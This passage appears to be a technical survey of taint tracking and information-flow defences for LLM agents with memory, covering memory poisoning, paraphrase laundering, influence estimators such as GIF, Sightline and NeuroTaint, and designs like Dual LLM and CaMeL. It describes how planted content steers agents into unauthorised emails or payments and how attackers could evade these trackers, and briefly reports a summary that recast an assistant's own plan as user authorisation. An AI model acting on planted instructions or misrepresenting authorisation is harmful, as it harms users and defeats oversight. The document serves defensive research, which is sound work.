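|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list that the agent edits | 85% | 0% | 74% | 51% |
| Facts that a second model extracts | 80% | 0% | 94% | 65% |
| Searchable excerpts of old conversations | 85% | 0% | 99% | 71% |
| Recent conversations in full | 100% | 0% | 86% | 57% |

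With GPT-5-mini, 15% to 85% of attacks succeeded without labels and none succeeded with them. The exact rates are unstable. When Piet and colleagues shuffled the harmless sessions for two memory types, the success rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for one and 43 for the other.

The labels work like ADEPT-50's high-water mark with only two levels. Opening the inbox or retrieving a tainted entry taints the session, and the assistant may not send email for the rest of that session. The assistant must retrieve the planted instructions before it can act on them, and retrieving them blocks the email.

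Persistent labels therefore close the gaps in storage and between sessions, but they also bring back the union rule's overtainting. Two of the seven kinds of task required the assistant to send an email, and its completion rate on both fell to zero. This can lower the average completion rate by up to 29 points, about as much as it fell for three of the four memory types. If a user checks the inbox and then dictates a message about something else, the user cannot send the message, even if nothing in the inbox influenced it.

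The researchers also tried saving nothing from any session in which the assistant had opened the inbox. This cut successful attacks to 5% or less, but the assistant could no longer recall anything useful from those sessions.

These drawbacks come from correct labels. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) separates how useful a correct label is from whether a system can assign one at all. Summaries make it hard to assign the correct label.

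### A signature identifies the writer, not the source

MemLineage describes a memory system of the same name in which the user, agent or tool that writes an entry also signs it digitally. The signature covers the text, the trust label and the list of sources, so changing a label afterwards invalidates the signature. An append-only log records every entry. To delete an entry, the system adds a marker to the log and leaves the original record in place. Writing an entry takes about 0.2 milliseconds, so keeping labels takes almost no computing time.

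*MemLineage* also tested a version with signatures but no record of sources. This version rejected entries from unrecognised writers but failed when the agent itself wrote the harmful entry. In one test, the agent summarised an outside vendor's document and saved the summary under the user's name. In the next session, it retrieved only the summary and prepared an email. The email went out because the signature was genuine and the store listed no untrusted source.

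A label can disappear in the same way within one session. When a conversation grows too long for the model, an agent may replace the older part with a summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites a report from a user of the coding agent Codex that a summary presented the assistant's own plan as the user's authorisation, with no attacker involved.

Trusted tools can also hide an entry's source. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a memory that ranks entries by the trustworthiness of their source. When an attacker sent a false entry through a trusted tool, every attack succeeded if the entry took on the tool's rank, and none succeeded if it kept the rank of its original source. The paper did not build the tracking needed to carry the original rank through the tool, which it describes as the hard part.

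*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) adds a third route, in which an attacker plants several entries that appear to confirm one another. Louck wrote a small model of an agent's memory, with three entries and at most two sessions, and had a program check every state the model could reach. If the check before an action relied on an entry's wording, or on a list of sources inferred from the wording, the program found a successful attack in which the agent stores an untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on the paraphrase. Within this model, the system was secure only if it fixed each entry's origin when it wrote the entry.

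This result does not rule out all lineage records. Software can record which notes it put into a prompt without interpreting them, and paraphrasing does not alter that record. However, the record does not show which notes affected the output. Louck's own system applies the union rule to every derived entry. It stopped every attack in Louck's tests without blocking legitimate tasks, but in those tasks trusted sources could confirm the outside information. The system also relies on correct labels at the point of entry, so a compromised tool on the trusted list would still produce trusted entries.

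The model that writes a summary cannot be relied on to preserve the taint label. In Xu and colleagues' study of memory laundering, models presented outside content as the user's own history in at least 96% of malicious cases based on AgentDojo. A filter that searched the summaries for signs of outside origin did not lower the attack success rate in any of four tests, because the summaries no longer contained those signs. Prompting the models to mention their sources in the summary did not reliably help either.

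Xu and colleagues propose a system that stores each entry's source in separate fields that the model cannot change. If an entry's field is empty, the system treats its source as unknown. In their tests, it blocked every unauthorised high-risk action while the fields were intact. When they removed the source from 20% of entries, it still blocked every such action but completed only 81% of legitimate actions. A missing label need not cause undertainting, but a system that does not assume unlabelled entries are trustworthy will overtaint instead.

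### Filters that read the summary

Some systems check a note's text before saving it instead of relying on labels. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia et al., 2026) tested such defences on 1,227 cases. One defence, which checks each new entry for consistency, cut the success rate of attacks from 45% to 5% when a single entry contained plainly harmful content. It was less effective when the harm was spread over several entries (52% to 23%) or when an entry mattered only in a particular later situation (77% to 28%). Like the vendor's account number, such entries contain little for a filter to detect when they are saved.

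A summary can also pass a filter and still transmit the quality the filter is meant to catch. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with hostile language in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*. They ran 200 pairs of simulated online discussions among AI agents. The two discussions in each pair had the same setup, except that the first agent to reply was hostile in one and constructive in the other. The remaining agents had neutral instructions, and each saw the message it was answering and a running summary of the discussion.

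A classifier scored every text for toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold. The summaries averaged 0.085 after a hostile start and 0.0007 after a constructive one. All of them scored below the threshold, so a filter would have passed them. A summary might say only that the discussion had become heated and that participants strongly disagreed. Yet the messages that followed these summaries averaged 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one.

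The summaries did not cause all of this difference, because the agents could also read the message they were answering. When they saw only the summary, the gap fell from 0.140 to 0.097, and the average over all later messages rose by 0.012. The main experiment used GPT-4o mini. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 0.015. The experiment is good evidence that influence can survive a summary that a filter would pass, but the size of the effect depends on the model and the set-up.

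Removing toxic passages from the messages before the model summarised them reduced the gap to 0.0004, compared with 0.086 when the researchers rewrote toxic summaries afterwards. The comparison is somewhat biased towards early removal, which also cleaned the messages that later agents read directly.

The union rule would have labelled every summary in the hostile runs, regardless of the classifier's score, but it would also have labelled every later message written from those summaries, including the polite ones.

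### What deletion leaves behind

To delete a record on request, a system has to find every note that drew on it, which requires the same information as taint tracking. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, existing systems usually delete one copy while summaries and other derived copies survive. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists conversation logs, search indexes, shared stores and audit records among the places where traces can remain.

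In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how often information survives in summaries after the original record is deleted. They planted random codes in users' chat histories, had a model condense each session into key facts, and then deleted the codes in several ways. In tests on 50 histories, deleting only the original record left the code recoverable from a summary in about 20% of cases. The rate was about the same when they deleted nothing, so deleting the original did not make codes harder to recover from the summaries. Most codes were missing because the summaries had left them out before any deletion.

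Each of three fixes reduced the rate to zero: rewriting the affected summaries from cleaned text, deleting the codes from every copy, and replacing the codes with a redaction mark. The test counted only exact copies, which suits a random code but would miss a diagnosis that a summary paraphrased.

Records of derivation can be used to find copies of a deleted record, but not clues that came from other sources. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) designed 456 secrets for long simulated conversations, along with ordinary messages that together imply each secret. For example, a contract names a firm, a filing names the firm's owner, and a record of a dinner names the owner's spouse. They deleted the message that stated the secret and everything derived from it, but a model given the remaining clues could still work out 85–99% of the secrets.

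Zhang and colleagues also let a model choose ten more messages to delete from 20 search results. No secret needed more than five further deletions, but 39–76% of the secrets were still recoverable, partly because the search had not found all the clues. They planted the clues deliberately, so these figures do not show how often real secrets survive deletion. Even a perfect taint tracker would correctly leave such clues unlabeled, because they did not depend on the deleted message, and the secret could still be recovered.

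### MemLineage's weighted graph

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) calls for labelling rules that survive paraphrasing without restricting agents too much. MemLineage tries to provide such rules by recording every source of a note but passing on labels only from the sources that mattered.

The record takes the form of a graph. An arrow runs from note p to note c if p was in the prompt when the model wrote c. In that case p is a *parent* of c. Each arrow has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1, which estimates how much p influenced c. Each note also has a trust level, and higher numbers mean less trust:

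| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Trusted |
| 1 | Derived from trusted notes |
| 2 | Derived from untrusted notes |
| 3 | External, such as a web page |

The system calculates the level of a new note from those of its parents:

```
trust(c) = max over all parents p of  [w(p, c) > τ] · trust(p)
```

The square bracket equals 1 if the weight is above the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The new note therefore takes the least trusted level among the parents whose weights are above τ. Suppose the vendor's page, at level 3, has a weight of 0.4 in the overnight summary. With a threshold of 0.3, the summary gets level 3. With a threshold of 0.5, the page drops out of the calculation, and the summary counts as trusted if all the other notes are trusted.

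*MemLineage* proves that, under this rule, a note c is untrusted if a chain of notes leads to it from an untrusted source and every weight along the chain is above τ. The proof is by induction along the chain. The source has level 2 or 3. If any note in the chain has level 2 or 3, the next note has a strong parent at that level, so the maximum for the next note is at least 2.

The theorem takes the weights as given. If an estimate is too low, the condition fails and the theorem does not apply, even if the source determined every word of the note. Its guarantee is therefore much weaker than noninterference.

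There are three ways to set the weights. The simplest gives every note in the prompt a weight of 1, which is the union rule. Another has a second model score each parent's influence. The third uses the model's attention weights, which requires access to its internals. The paper leaves testing this method to later work.

Errors in the weights matter more when an agent summarises its own summaries. In the paper's main example, the first weight is 0.9 and each later weight is 0.7 times the one before. With a threshold of 0.3, the label of an untrusted page fares as follows:

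| Summary | Weight of its parent | Above 0.3? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | Yes | Untrusted |
| Second | 0.63 | Yes | Untrusted |
| Third | 0.441 | Yes | Untrusted |
| Fourth | 0.309 | Yes | Untrusted |
| Fifth | 0.216 | No | Trusted |

The label survives four steps and disappears at the fifth, so any note written from the fifth summary alone has a trusted parent. Raising the threshold makes the tracker less strict: at 0.5, the label would be lost at the third step. Keeping it through all five steps requires a threshold below 0.216. A designer who tested only single summaries could easily choose a threshold that is too high for longer chains.

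These weights came from a script, not a model. The paper calls the pattern realistic but does not show that a real model's scores would fall this way. A model that compares each summary only with the one before it might give every step a similar score. The label would then either persist indefinitely or disappear at the first step.

Merging many notes at once may be a more common cause of low weights. One page among 20 notes contributes little to the overall summary, even if it supplies the only account number. *MemLineage* includes a scripted test of this kind, with high-weight trusted parents and a low-weight untrusted one. With a threshold of 0.3, the attack succeeded when the untrusted parent's weight was 0.2 and failed when it was 0.5.

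### When no parent is strong enough

If none of a note's parents has a weight above the threshold, MemLineage labels the note trusted. The paper calls this default conservative because the rule never invents an untrusted source. But it is the most permissive choice for the check before a payment or an email. An attacker who could get the second model to give every parent a low score would remove the untrusted label. To make this harder, the system passes the notes to that model as quoted data and tells it not to follow instructions in them, but some risk remains, according to the paper.

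The same default applies to a note with no recorded parents. MemLineage normally treats the notes the agent retrieved last as the parents of whatever it writes next. In one test, the agent wrote a note from untrusted text without retrieving anything just beforehand or naming the source. MemLineage treated the note as trusted, and the attack succeeded.

A stricter default can treat notes with no parents as untrusted or refuse any sensitive action based on them. Refusal stopped the attack in the test, but it also blocked one of four harmless workflows, in which the user saves an instruction to send an email and the agent carries it out later. That note has no parents because the user wrote it. Under the stricter default, the user would have to confirm the email again or link the note to a trusted source. Four scripted workflows are not enough to estimate an error rate, but saving a reminder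 is an ordinary use of an assistant's memory.

In MemLineage's main result, none of three simulated attacks succeeded. Every parent had a weight of 1 in those tests, so the system was applying the union rule and the result did not depend on influence estimates. The system also completed all four harmless workflows in this mode, but none of them required a sensitive action from a prompt that mixed trusted and untrusted text. In 13 cases that did, a check on the whole prompt refused every legitimate action, but a finer rule for individual tool arguments allowed nine of them.

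The trials with live models were small. An agent summarised an outside document in one session and used the summary in the next. Without a defence, gpt-5.3-codex made the unauthorised tool call in five of 20 trials and gpt-5.4-mini in two of ten. A third model, gpt-5.2, never attempted the call. With MemLineage, the call succeeded in none of 20 trials for gpt-5.3-codex and none of ten for gpt-5.4-mini, but the paper's 95% intervals still allow true success rates of up to 16% and 28%, respectively. The paper reports no trial in which a real model estimated the weights.

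## Estimating which inputs influenced an output

Other researchers have built methods that estimate influence from actual model calls, and these methods could supply the weights MemLineage needs. Many of them assume that a flow has a size, an idea security researchers had already used to identify false alarms in ordinary programs.

### Measuring a flow in bits

*Quantitative information flow* measures how much one piece of data reveals about another. If changes to an input can produce N different outputs, the output reveals at most log₂ N bits about that input. An ordinary taint label is the same whether one bit flowed or a million.

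*Quantitative Information Flow as Network Flow Capacity* (McCamant and Ernst, 2008) models a program's run as a network of pipes, each with a capacity in bits. The run can reveal no more than the network can carry from the secret inputs to the public outputs. Newsome, McCamant and Song applied a similar measure to integrity in *Measuring Channel Capacity to Distinguish Undue Influence* (2009). They estimated how many different values an attacker's input could give to a sensitive item, such as the address a program jumps to, and used this to separate real attacks from a taint tracker's false alarms.

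Measuring influence in bits can distinguish a harmless jump from an attack when both depend on labelled data. Suppose the network tool tcpdump uses the first byte of a packet to choose from a table of 64 printing routines. That byte can select one of 64 addresses, which is six bits of influence. An attacker who has overwritten a 32-bit return address can select any of about four billion addresses, which is 32 bits. A limit of 16 bits would allow the harmless jump and stop the attack.

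The same measure works for a language model in principle. Xu and colleagues, who built PRISM, describe a model call as a channel whose capacity ranges from zero, when none of an input reaches the output, to full, when the output preserves all of it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with soft ones that record how much information an output carries about each source. But nobody can run a model on every possible note and count the different replies, so practical methods must measure something easier.

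### Writing the output again

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, use an estimate only to decide which inputs to leave out. They then have the model write its answer again without them:

1. The model answers with all the documents in its prompt.
2. The system picks a more permissive label, such as "trusted", and sets aside every document that this label does not allow. It calculates how probable the original answer would have been with only the remaining documents.
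3. If the answer is still nearly as probable, the model writes a new answer from the remaining documents alone.
4. The system returns the new answer with the more permissive label.

The test in the second step uses *perplexity*, which measures how much the text surprises the model. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens. The rise in perplexity must stay within a tolerance λ:

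```
perplexity(answer, permitted documents) − perplexity(answer, all documents) ≤ λ
```

Testing labels takes far less work than testing sets of documents. Twenty notes have more than a million subsets, but if the only labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", one test is enough. With more labels, the system starts from the most restrictive label and works down, abandoning a branch when a test fails. This search is guaranteed to find all the best labels only if adding a document never makes the answer less probable, which is not always true.

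The new answer can safely carry the more permissive label because the model wrote it from a prompt without the other documents. The system still applies the union rule, but to a shorter prompt, so the label is safe even if the estimate of influence was inaccurate.

Rewriting the summary without the vendor's page matters because the estimate of the page's influence can easily be wrong. Suppose the overnight summary is 300 tokens long and has a perplexity of 2, and eight of its tokens give the attacker's account number. Without the page, the model might assign each of those eight tokens a probability of about one in ten. Averaged over 300 tokens, this raises the perplexity only to about 2.13. With a tolerance of 0.2, the system would treat the page as having little influence. Removing the label from the original summary would then let the payment through. The rewritten summary, however, comes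 from the other 19 notes and cannot contain a number that appeared only on the page. The user loses some information, but the mistake does not help the attacker.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on synthetic personal details, news articles and conversations with an agent. The method found exactly the right label in at least 75% of cases on every dataset. In over 85% of cases in the agent conversations, it gave a more permissive label than a baseline that used the model's introspection. The method assumes that the documents arrive with correct labels. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) points out that it calculates labels without enforcing any checks. Costa and colleagues write that their framework could accommodate the method, but they leave it out for simplicity.

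### What the choice of inputs reveals

Leaving out a document does not remove all its influence, because the system reads the document before deciding whether to leave it out. If the vendor's page has little effect on the overnight summary, the user gets a trusted summary written from the other 19 notes, and the attacker cannot change its wording. But the attacker can prevent the user from getting a trusted summary by filling the page with material that dominates the overnight summary. The test then fails, the summary stays untrusted, and the check blocks the email to the partner.

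With two labels, that decision carries at most one bit per call. This leak resembles the one under no-sensitive-upgrade, where an observer learns something from whether the program finishes. When the labels track confidentiality, someone who can see whether a public summary appeared learns something about the secret document, and repeated calls can reveal more.

More labels allow a larger leak. If each of n sources has its own label, there are up to 2ⁿ possible selections, so the choice among them can carry up to n bits. One document might determine whether the system keeps another, and the final answer would not carry the first document's label.

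A system can avoid this by always writing two summaries, one from the trusted notes and one from all the notes. The untrusted text then cannot affect what the trusted summary contains or whether it exists. This requires an extra model call each time, and the trusted summary will lack any information found only in the untrusted notes.

### What attention reveals

*RTBAS* (2025) also redacts data that it judges irrelevant. Before a tool call, a screener decides which parts of the conversation matter, using either a language model or attention weights. RTBAS passes on only the labels of those parts. On AgentDojo, it stopped every attack that violated the policy and reduced the number of tasks the agent completed under attack by less than 2%.

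Attention alone is weaker evidence of influence, because a model can attend to a passage without using it. Xu and colleagues, who built Sightline, prove that no amount of attention to a passage guarantees that it influenced the output, since an attention head can give a passage almost all its weight and pass on nothing from it. They also reimplemented the attention screener from RTBAS and tested it on 476 replies that repeated a planted name, word, number or web address exactly. The screener detected only 42% to 77% of these obvious flows, depending on the model.

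RTBAS would not necessarily miss as many attacks, because it also redacts any input its screener overlooks, so the text cannot affect the tool call. The same error would cause undertainting in a system that used attention to remove labels without redacting the inputs, as MemLineage proposes for one of its three ways of setting weights.

### How a small change moves the output

GIF, the method of Štorek and colleagues, measures sensitivity instead. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. GIF considers a small random change to the embeddings of one stretch of the prompt and estimates how much the next output token would reveal about that change. Its measure is an estimate of *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

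```
GIF = ½ · [log₂(1 + τ·s₁) + log₂(1 + τ·s₂) + …]
```

Here τ is the variance of the random change, and each s measures how strongly the next-token probabilities respond when the embeddings move in one direction. If τ·s is 3 in one direction and zero in the others, the flow is ½ · log₂ 4, or one bit. The paper writes the sum as ½ log det(I + τM), where M is a matrix whose eigenvalues are the s values.

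Calculating M exactly is far too slow for long agent runs, so Štorek and colleagues approximate the sum of the s values with random probes. On 150 sampled tokens, even their roughest approximation ranked the inputs in almost the same order as the exact calculation (rank correlation 0.96).

In the hiring example, GIF correctly gives its highest score, 82 bits, to the main influence, the instruction hidden in the CV. But the score measures only how the output responds to small changes around this particular prompt. Newsome and colleagues' measure would instead count the recommendations that an applicant could obtain by writing a different CV.

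Štorek and colleagues have a computer-checked proof that GIF is sound in a local sense:

```
true flow ≤ GIF + a remainder that shrinks faster than τ
```

The remainder becomes negligible compared with τ as the random change gets smaller, but the theorem does not bound the remainder for a change of any fixed size. Replacing the vendor's page with another page is a very large change because every token may change, and the model may behave differently near the replacement than near the original.

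An input can determine an output even when a small change to the input has almost no effect, just as a slight push on a light switch does nothing to the lamp. Sightline proves that a model can behave this way. In its example, an input determines which of two tokens the model writes, and the model is almost certain of its choice. The gradient and GIF's measure of sensitivity are both below one millionth, yet reversing the input reverses the output. Such certainty is common. For one in five outputs, Qwen3-8B gave one token more than 99% of the probability. This is likely for short decisions, such as whether to approve an invoice.

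The two teams therefore disagree about what a score of zero means. Štorek and colleagues describe an agent that turned private notes into a public Reddit comment, which included a neighbour's name but not the home address. GIF gave the address a flow of zero, while an attention measure gave it 9%. Štorek and colleagues present GIF's ability to certify zero flow as a way to avoid overtainting. If the Sightline researchers are right, the zero shows only that a slightly different address would have left the comment unchanged.

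High scores are more useful. Štorek and colleagues tested GIF on agent runs with six open models, and counted how many of the 50 highest-ranked prompt tokens belonged to text that the benchmark marked as an injected instruction or private information. On AgentDojo, a run with a successful attack scored higher than a run without one about 91% of the time, compared with 84% for their version of the RTBAS attention method (chance would give 50%). For leaks of private data in web tasks, the figures were 75% for GIF and 57% for the attention method.

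They also gave the top one to three passages to a language model that judged whether to allow each action. The judge did about as well as it did with the full transcript, or better, and used 59% to 73% fewer tokens on AgentDojo and another injection benchmark. A reviewer can use GIF in this way to decide where to look. Removing a label because of a low score is much riskier, since a low score is weak evidence that an input had no effect.

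### A threshold with a known miss rate

None of these estimates comes with an error rate. Sightline was designed to supply one. It examines a finished model call in four steps:

1. The model runs once over the recorded prompt and reply, without generating new text.
2. For each input, Sightline records how much every attention head attended to it while producing the reply. For Qwen3-8B, this gives 3,456 numbers per input.
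3. A statistical model trained on labelled examples turns these numbers into a score for how likely it is that the reply used the input.
4. Sightline drops the input's label if the score is below a threshold.

Three language models labelled each example from its prompt and reply, according to whether the reply visibly reflected the input. An input that shifted the probabilities without visibly affecting the reply does not count as a flow.

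The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a method that uses past scores to limit the rate of future errors. Suppose there are 999 groups of related code repositories. Sightline's developers draw one real flow at random from each group and note its score. To allow a 1% miss rate, they set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. They then draw a flow from a new group in the same way. If the new group comes from the same population as the others, the new flow's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold and is missed is at most ten in 1,000.

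This reasoning works for any score, even a poor one, but a better score removes more unnecessary labels at the same miss rate. In tests on repositories new to Sightline, it missed about 1% of real flows and removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. The best rival method removed 22% to 38%.

The practical gain is modest because only 12% to 14% of inputs in these programs had no visible effect. Out of 1,000 inputs, Sightline would remove roughly 57 to 85 of about 130 unnecessary labels and wrongly remove about nine of the other 870.

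The 1% is also an average, and misses can cluster. In a separate analysis that allowed a 5% miss rate, Sightline missed 10.1% of flows in the fifth of outputs the model was most confident about. Setting a separate threshold for each fifth fixed this. The average miss rate also held when the developers set the threshold using a different collection of programs.

The guarantee requires that new inputs resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and an attacker can break that condition by writing a page to get a low score. On AgentDojo, with a threshold set to miss 5%, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels in a sample of 120 tool-call turns, and a policy that used the remaining labels still blocked all 34 attack calls. But those attacks aimed to mislead the agent, not to lower a score in Sightline, so the result is little evidence of how well Sightline would work against an attacker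 who knows it is there.

### Auditing a finished run

If an agent has memory, a taint tracker also has to connect the agent's actions to things it read in earlier sessions. *Ghost in the Agent* introduces NeuroTaint, which does this by analyzing the agent's logs after a run. It can therefore identify a payment that a web page influenced, but only after the agent has made the payment.

NeuroTaint builds a graph of what the agent read, stored, retrieved and did. It saves labels alongside stored text and restores them when the agent retrieves it. For each sensitive action, the graph supplies the sources that could have contributed, and NeuroTaint looks for evidence of each one, starting with the cheapest test:

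1. It checks whether a random code that it attached to the source appears in the action.
2. It measures how much wording the source and the action share.
3. It converts both into vectors that represent their meaning and compares the vectors.
4. It repeats that comparison with short passages of the source, because a planted paragraph may have little effect on the vector for a whole page.
5. If nothing matches, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action had the source contained only neutral text.

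Each test has its own weakness. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* states that comparing vectors fails on short or restructured outputs. For example, the output "yes" can reveal a secret without resembling it. The last test relies on a model's prediction of what the agent would have done. It also replaces only one source at a time, so it may find no influence when two notes contain the same instruction, because either note alone would have been enough to produce the output.

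Xu and colleagues measured this weakness in a related method that removes one input and checks how far the output's probability falls. When they added two more copies of the relevant text to the prompt, the method's ability to tell that text from a distractor fell from between 93% and 97% to between 54% and 69%, where chance is again 50%. Sightline stayed above 98%. Duplicates do not cause the same problem for Siddiqui and colleagues' method, because if the trusted notes also contain the account number, a summary rewritten from them does get the number from a trusted source.

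*Ghost in the Agent* tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a new benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. A source is meant to influence a sink in 200 of the scenarios, while the rest may contain both without any intended influence between them. NeuroTaint missed 13 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms on the other 200 scenarios. A baseline that the paper calls FIDES missed 92 flows and raised 106 false alarms.

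| Type of scenario | Number | NeuroTaint errors | Baseline errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow: copied text | 60 | 0 | 15 |
| Flow: text reworded over several steps | 42 | 7 | 11 |
| Flow: between sessions or agents | 30 | 2 | 25 |
| Flow: source changes the choice of action | 40 | 3 | 23 |
| Flow: other | 28 | 1 | 18 |
| No flow: ordinary | 180 | 1 | 94 |
| No flow: source and action share a topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
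| No flow: model could know the content anyway | 6 | 1 | 3 |

NeuroTaint missed flows mainly where repeated rewording had weakened the resemblance to the source. It raised false alarms in all 14 scenarios where a harmless source merely shared a topic with the action. The overall false-alarm rate was only 8% because such scenarios made up just 7% of the cases without a flow. They could be much more common in an agent's memory, which may hold a dozen notes about the same vendor. Merging notes by topic can slow the spread of labels, but it would make this problem worse.

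The test settings may also make NeuroTaint look more accurate than it is. The semantic similarity threshold was usually 0.60, but the paper reports a stricter one of 0.95 for "safe-control policies". If that phrase refers to the scenarios without a flow, NeuroTaint was harder to trigger in the cases where an alarm would have been wrong. A deployed auditor could not adjust the threshold this way because it would not know in advance which cases those were.

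The labels record what each scenario was designed to do. Two of the paper's authors reviewed all 400 templates and a selection of runs before scoring, and settled disagreements by asking whether the action should need the source's content. Nobody tested each run by changing the source and comparing the results. When Claude Opus 4.6 was the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 93.5% to 54.7%, but the paper notes that stronger models may stop an attack before it reaches the sink. The benchmark counts such runs as misses even though nothing flowed to the sink. Some of the 14 false alarms about shared topics might be correct by the standard of noninterference, because a harmless source can still affect an action's wording.

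The baseline's results are weak evidence about FIDES itself. The baseline looks for a known path from a source tool to a sink tool within one session, while FIDES applies the union rule. If FIDES's labels also persisted in memory and the sources were labeled correctly, that rule would flag every real flow in TaintBench and many of the harmless cases too. FIDES would then overtaint heavily, but it should not miss 92 flows. FIDES also controls what its planner reads, which an audit of a finished run cannot reproduce.

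The baseline flagged 54% of the scenarios with a flow and 53% of those without, so it barely distinguished them. It raised no alarms on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its misses. Beating this baseline shows that NeuroTaint finds more than a search for tool paths does, but not that it improves on the union rule.

### Errors over several steps

Even an estimator that works well on a single call can fail in a memory store, where information passes through one call after another. Suppose a tracker recognises a real influence 90% of the time, and has a 2% chance of attaching a false label because of any one clean note, perhaps because the note resembles an untrusted page. If the errors are independent:

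```
label survives five summaries in a row:        0.90⁵ = 59%
summary of ten clean notes gets a false label: 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%
```

The same store can therefore lose the vendor page's label while other summaries gain labels they should not have. Lower error rates delay the problem. With a 1% miss rate per step, the label survives five summaries 95% of the time. But if a job rewrites its summary every night, the label survives 30 nights only 74% of the time.

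Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If the tracker always misses one kind of note, which makes up 10% of the total, and never misses the others, then 90% of labels survive however many steps there are. But an attacker who learned to write that kind of note could evade the tracker every time. Repeated rewording instead lowers the share of labels that survive, since each step can make the next miss more likely. NeuroTaint's results fit this pattern. It missed none of the 60 copied texts but 17% of those reworded over several steps. A label can also reach a note by more than one route, which gives the tracker another chance to keep it.

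Rewriting a summary without the untrusted inputs prevents the gradual loss of labels, because each new label is based on what the model read. The exception is any information revealed by the choice of inputs. The drawback is that the store loses information. For example, if every nightly rewrite leaves out the vendor's page, the assistant will never remember the vendor's terms.

NeuroTaint also avoids repeated estimates by keeping the full list of possible sources through every step. It looks for evidence of influence only when the agent acts, by comparing the action with the original sources, so one missed influence in the middle of the chain does not erase a label. However, the list grows with every merge, and each source on it is another chance for a false alarm. If an action has 100 untrusted sources in its history and none of them affected it, a 2% false-alarm rate per source gives an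 87% chance of at least one false alarm.

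## Keeping stored content away from the model that decides

A tracker has to estimate influence only if the planner has read something untrusted. If a note's text never enters the planner's prompt, the union rule gives the planner's choices a trusted label. Several agent designs keep untrusted content in storage, let the planner refer to it by name, and check its label when a tool call uses it.

### Running a computation separately

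LIO, the Haskell library in which a program's current label rises with everything it reads, has an operation of this kind called `toLabeled`. Buiras, Stefan and Russo (2015), in *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems*, explain how it works:

1. The program chooses a label for the result in advance, such as "untrusted".
2. LIO runs the computation, and the current label rises as usual with whatever the computation reads.
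3. When the computation ends, LIO checks that the raised label may flow to the label chosen in advance.
4. LIO wraps the result in the chosen label and restores the current label to its earlier value.

The program now holds a wrapped result, which it can store or pass on without reading it. Its label rises only if it unwraps the result. In an example by Stefan and colleagues, a function fetches a confidential paper review, converts it to a web page and returns the page wrapped. The program that called the function can still write to public places until it unwraps the page.

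The program has to choose the label in advance because any code can read the label on a wrapper. If the label depended on what the computation had read, the computation could read an extra secret file only when a secret bit was 1, and the label would reveal the bit. Buiras and colleagues show a similar attack, in which code inside `toLabeled` uses a secret to decide whether to change a variable's label.

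The program can also learn something from whether and when the computation finishes. LIO prohibits `toLabeled` in programs that run several computations at once. These programs instead run the secret computation as a separate process, which keeps the caller's label low but doesn't determine when the caller may use the result. According to *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification* (2020), using the result requires waiting for that process and explicitly declassifying what it returns.

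### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a similar separation for agents. A *privileged* model reads the user's request and can call tools. A *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the steps are:

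1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and gives the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the reply as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

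Instructions hidden in the email can spoil the summary, but the privileged model never reads them. Willison let the controller pass a reply from the quarantined model to the privileged one only if the reply had to come from a fixed set of categories and the controller checked that it did. He still called the solution "pretty bad", partly because one programming mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would defeat it.

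The pattern protects the choice of tools but not the data that goes into them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes an example from researchers at Google DeepMind. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model extracts Bob's address from some meeting notes. If an attacker has altered the notes, the document goes to the attacker, even though the privileged model followed the user's request exactly. The vendor's account number would get through in the same way, so hiding text from the planner is not enough without labels.

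### CaMeL: a program with labelled values

CaMeL, which the DeepMind researchers published in 2025, adds the labels. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. To remind Bob of a meeting using the address in the user's last email, the program might be:

```
email   := get_last_email()
address := ask_quarantined("Find Bob's address", email)
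send_email(to = address, body = "Our meeting is tomorrow")
```

A special interpreter runs the program and records which values each variable came from. The email is untrusted, so the address is too. Before the last line runs, the interpreter applies the policy for sending email, which might require a trusted recipient. If the user doesn't already trust the address, the system can stop and ask.

CaMeL's labels, called *capabilities*, record where each value came from and who may receive it. As Girrens and Wang point out, FIDES also keeps a label for everything its planner has read. CaMeL's planner doesn't need one because it finishes writing the program before any untrusted text arrives.

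The program can include branches, and an untrusted value may determine which one runs. This is called *branch steering*. The attacker can choose among the actions already in the program but cannot add a new one.

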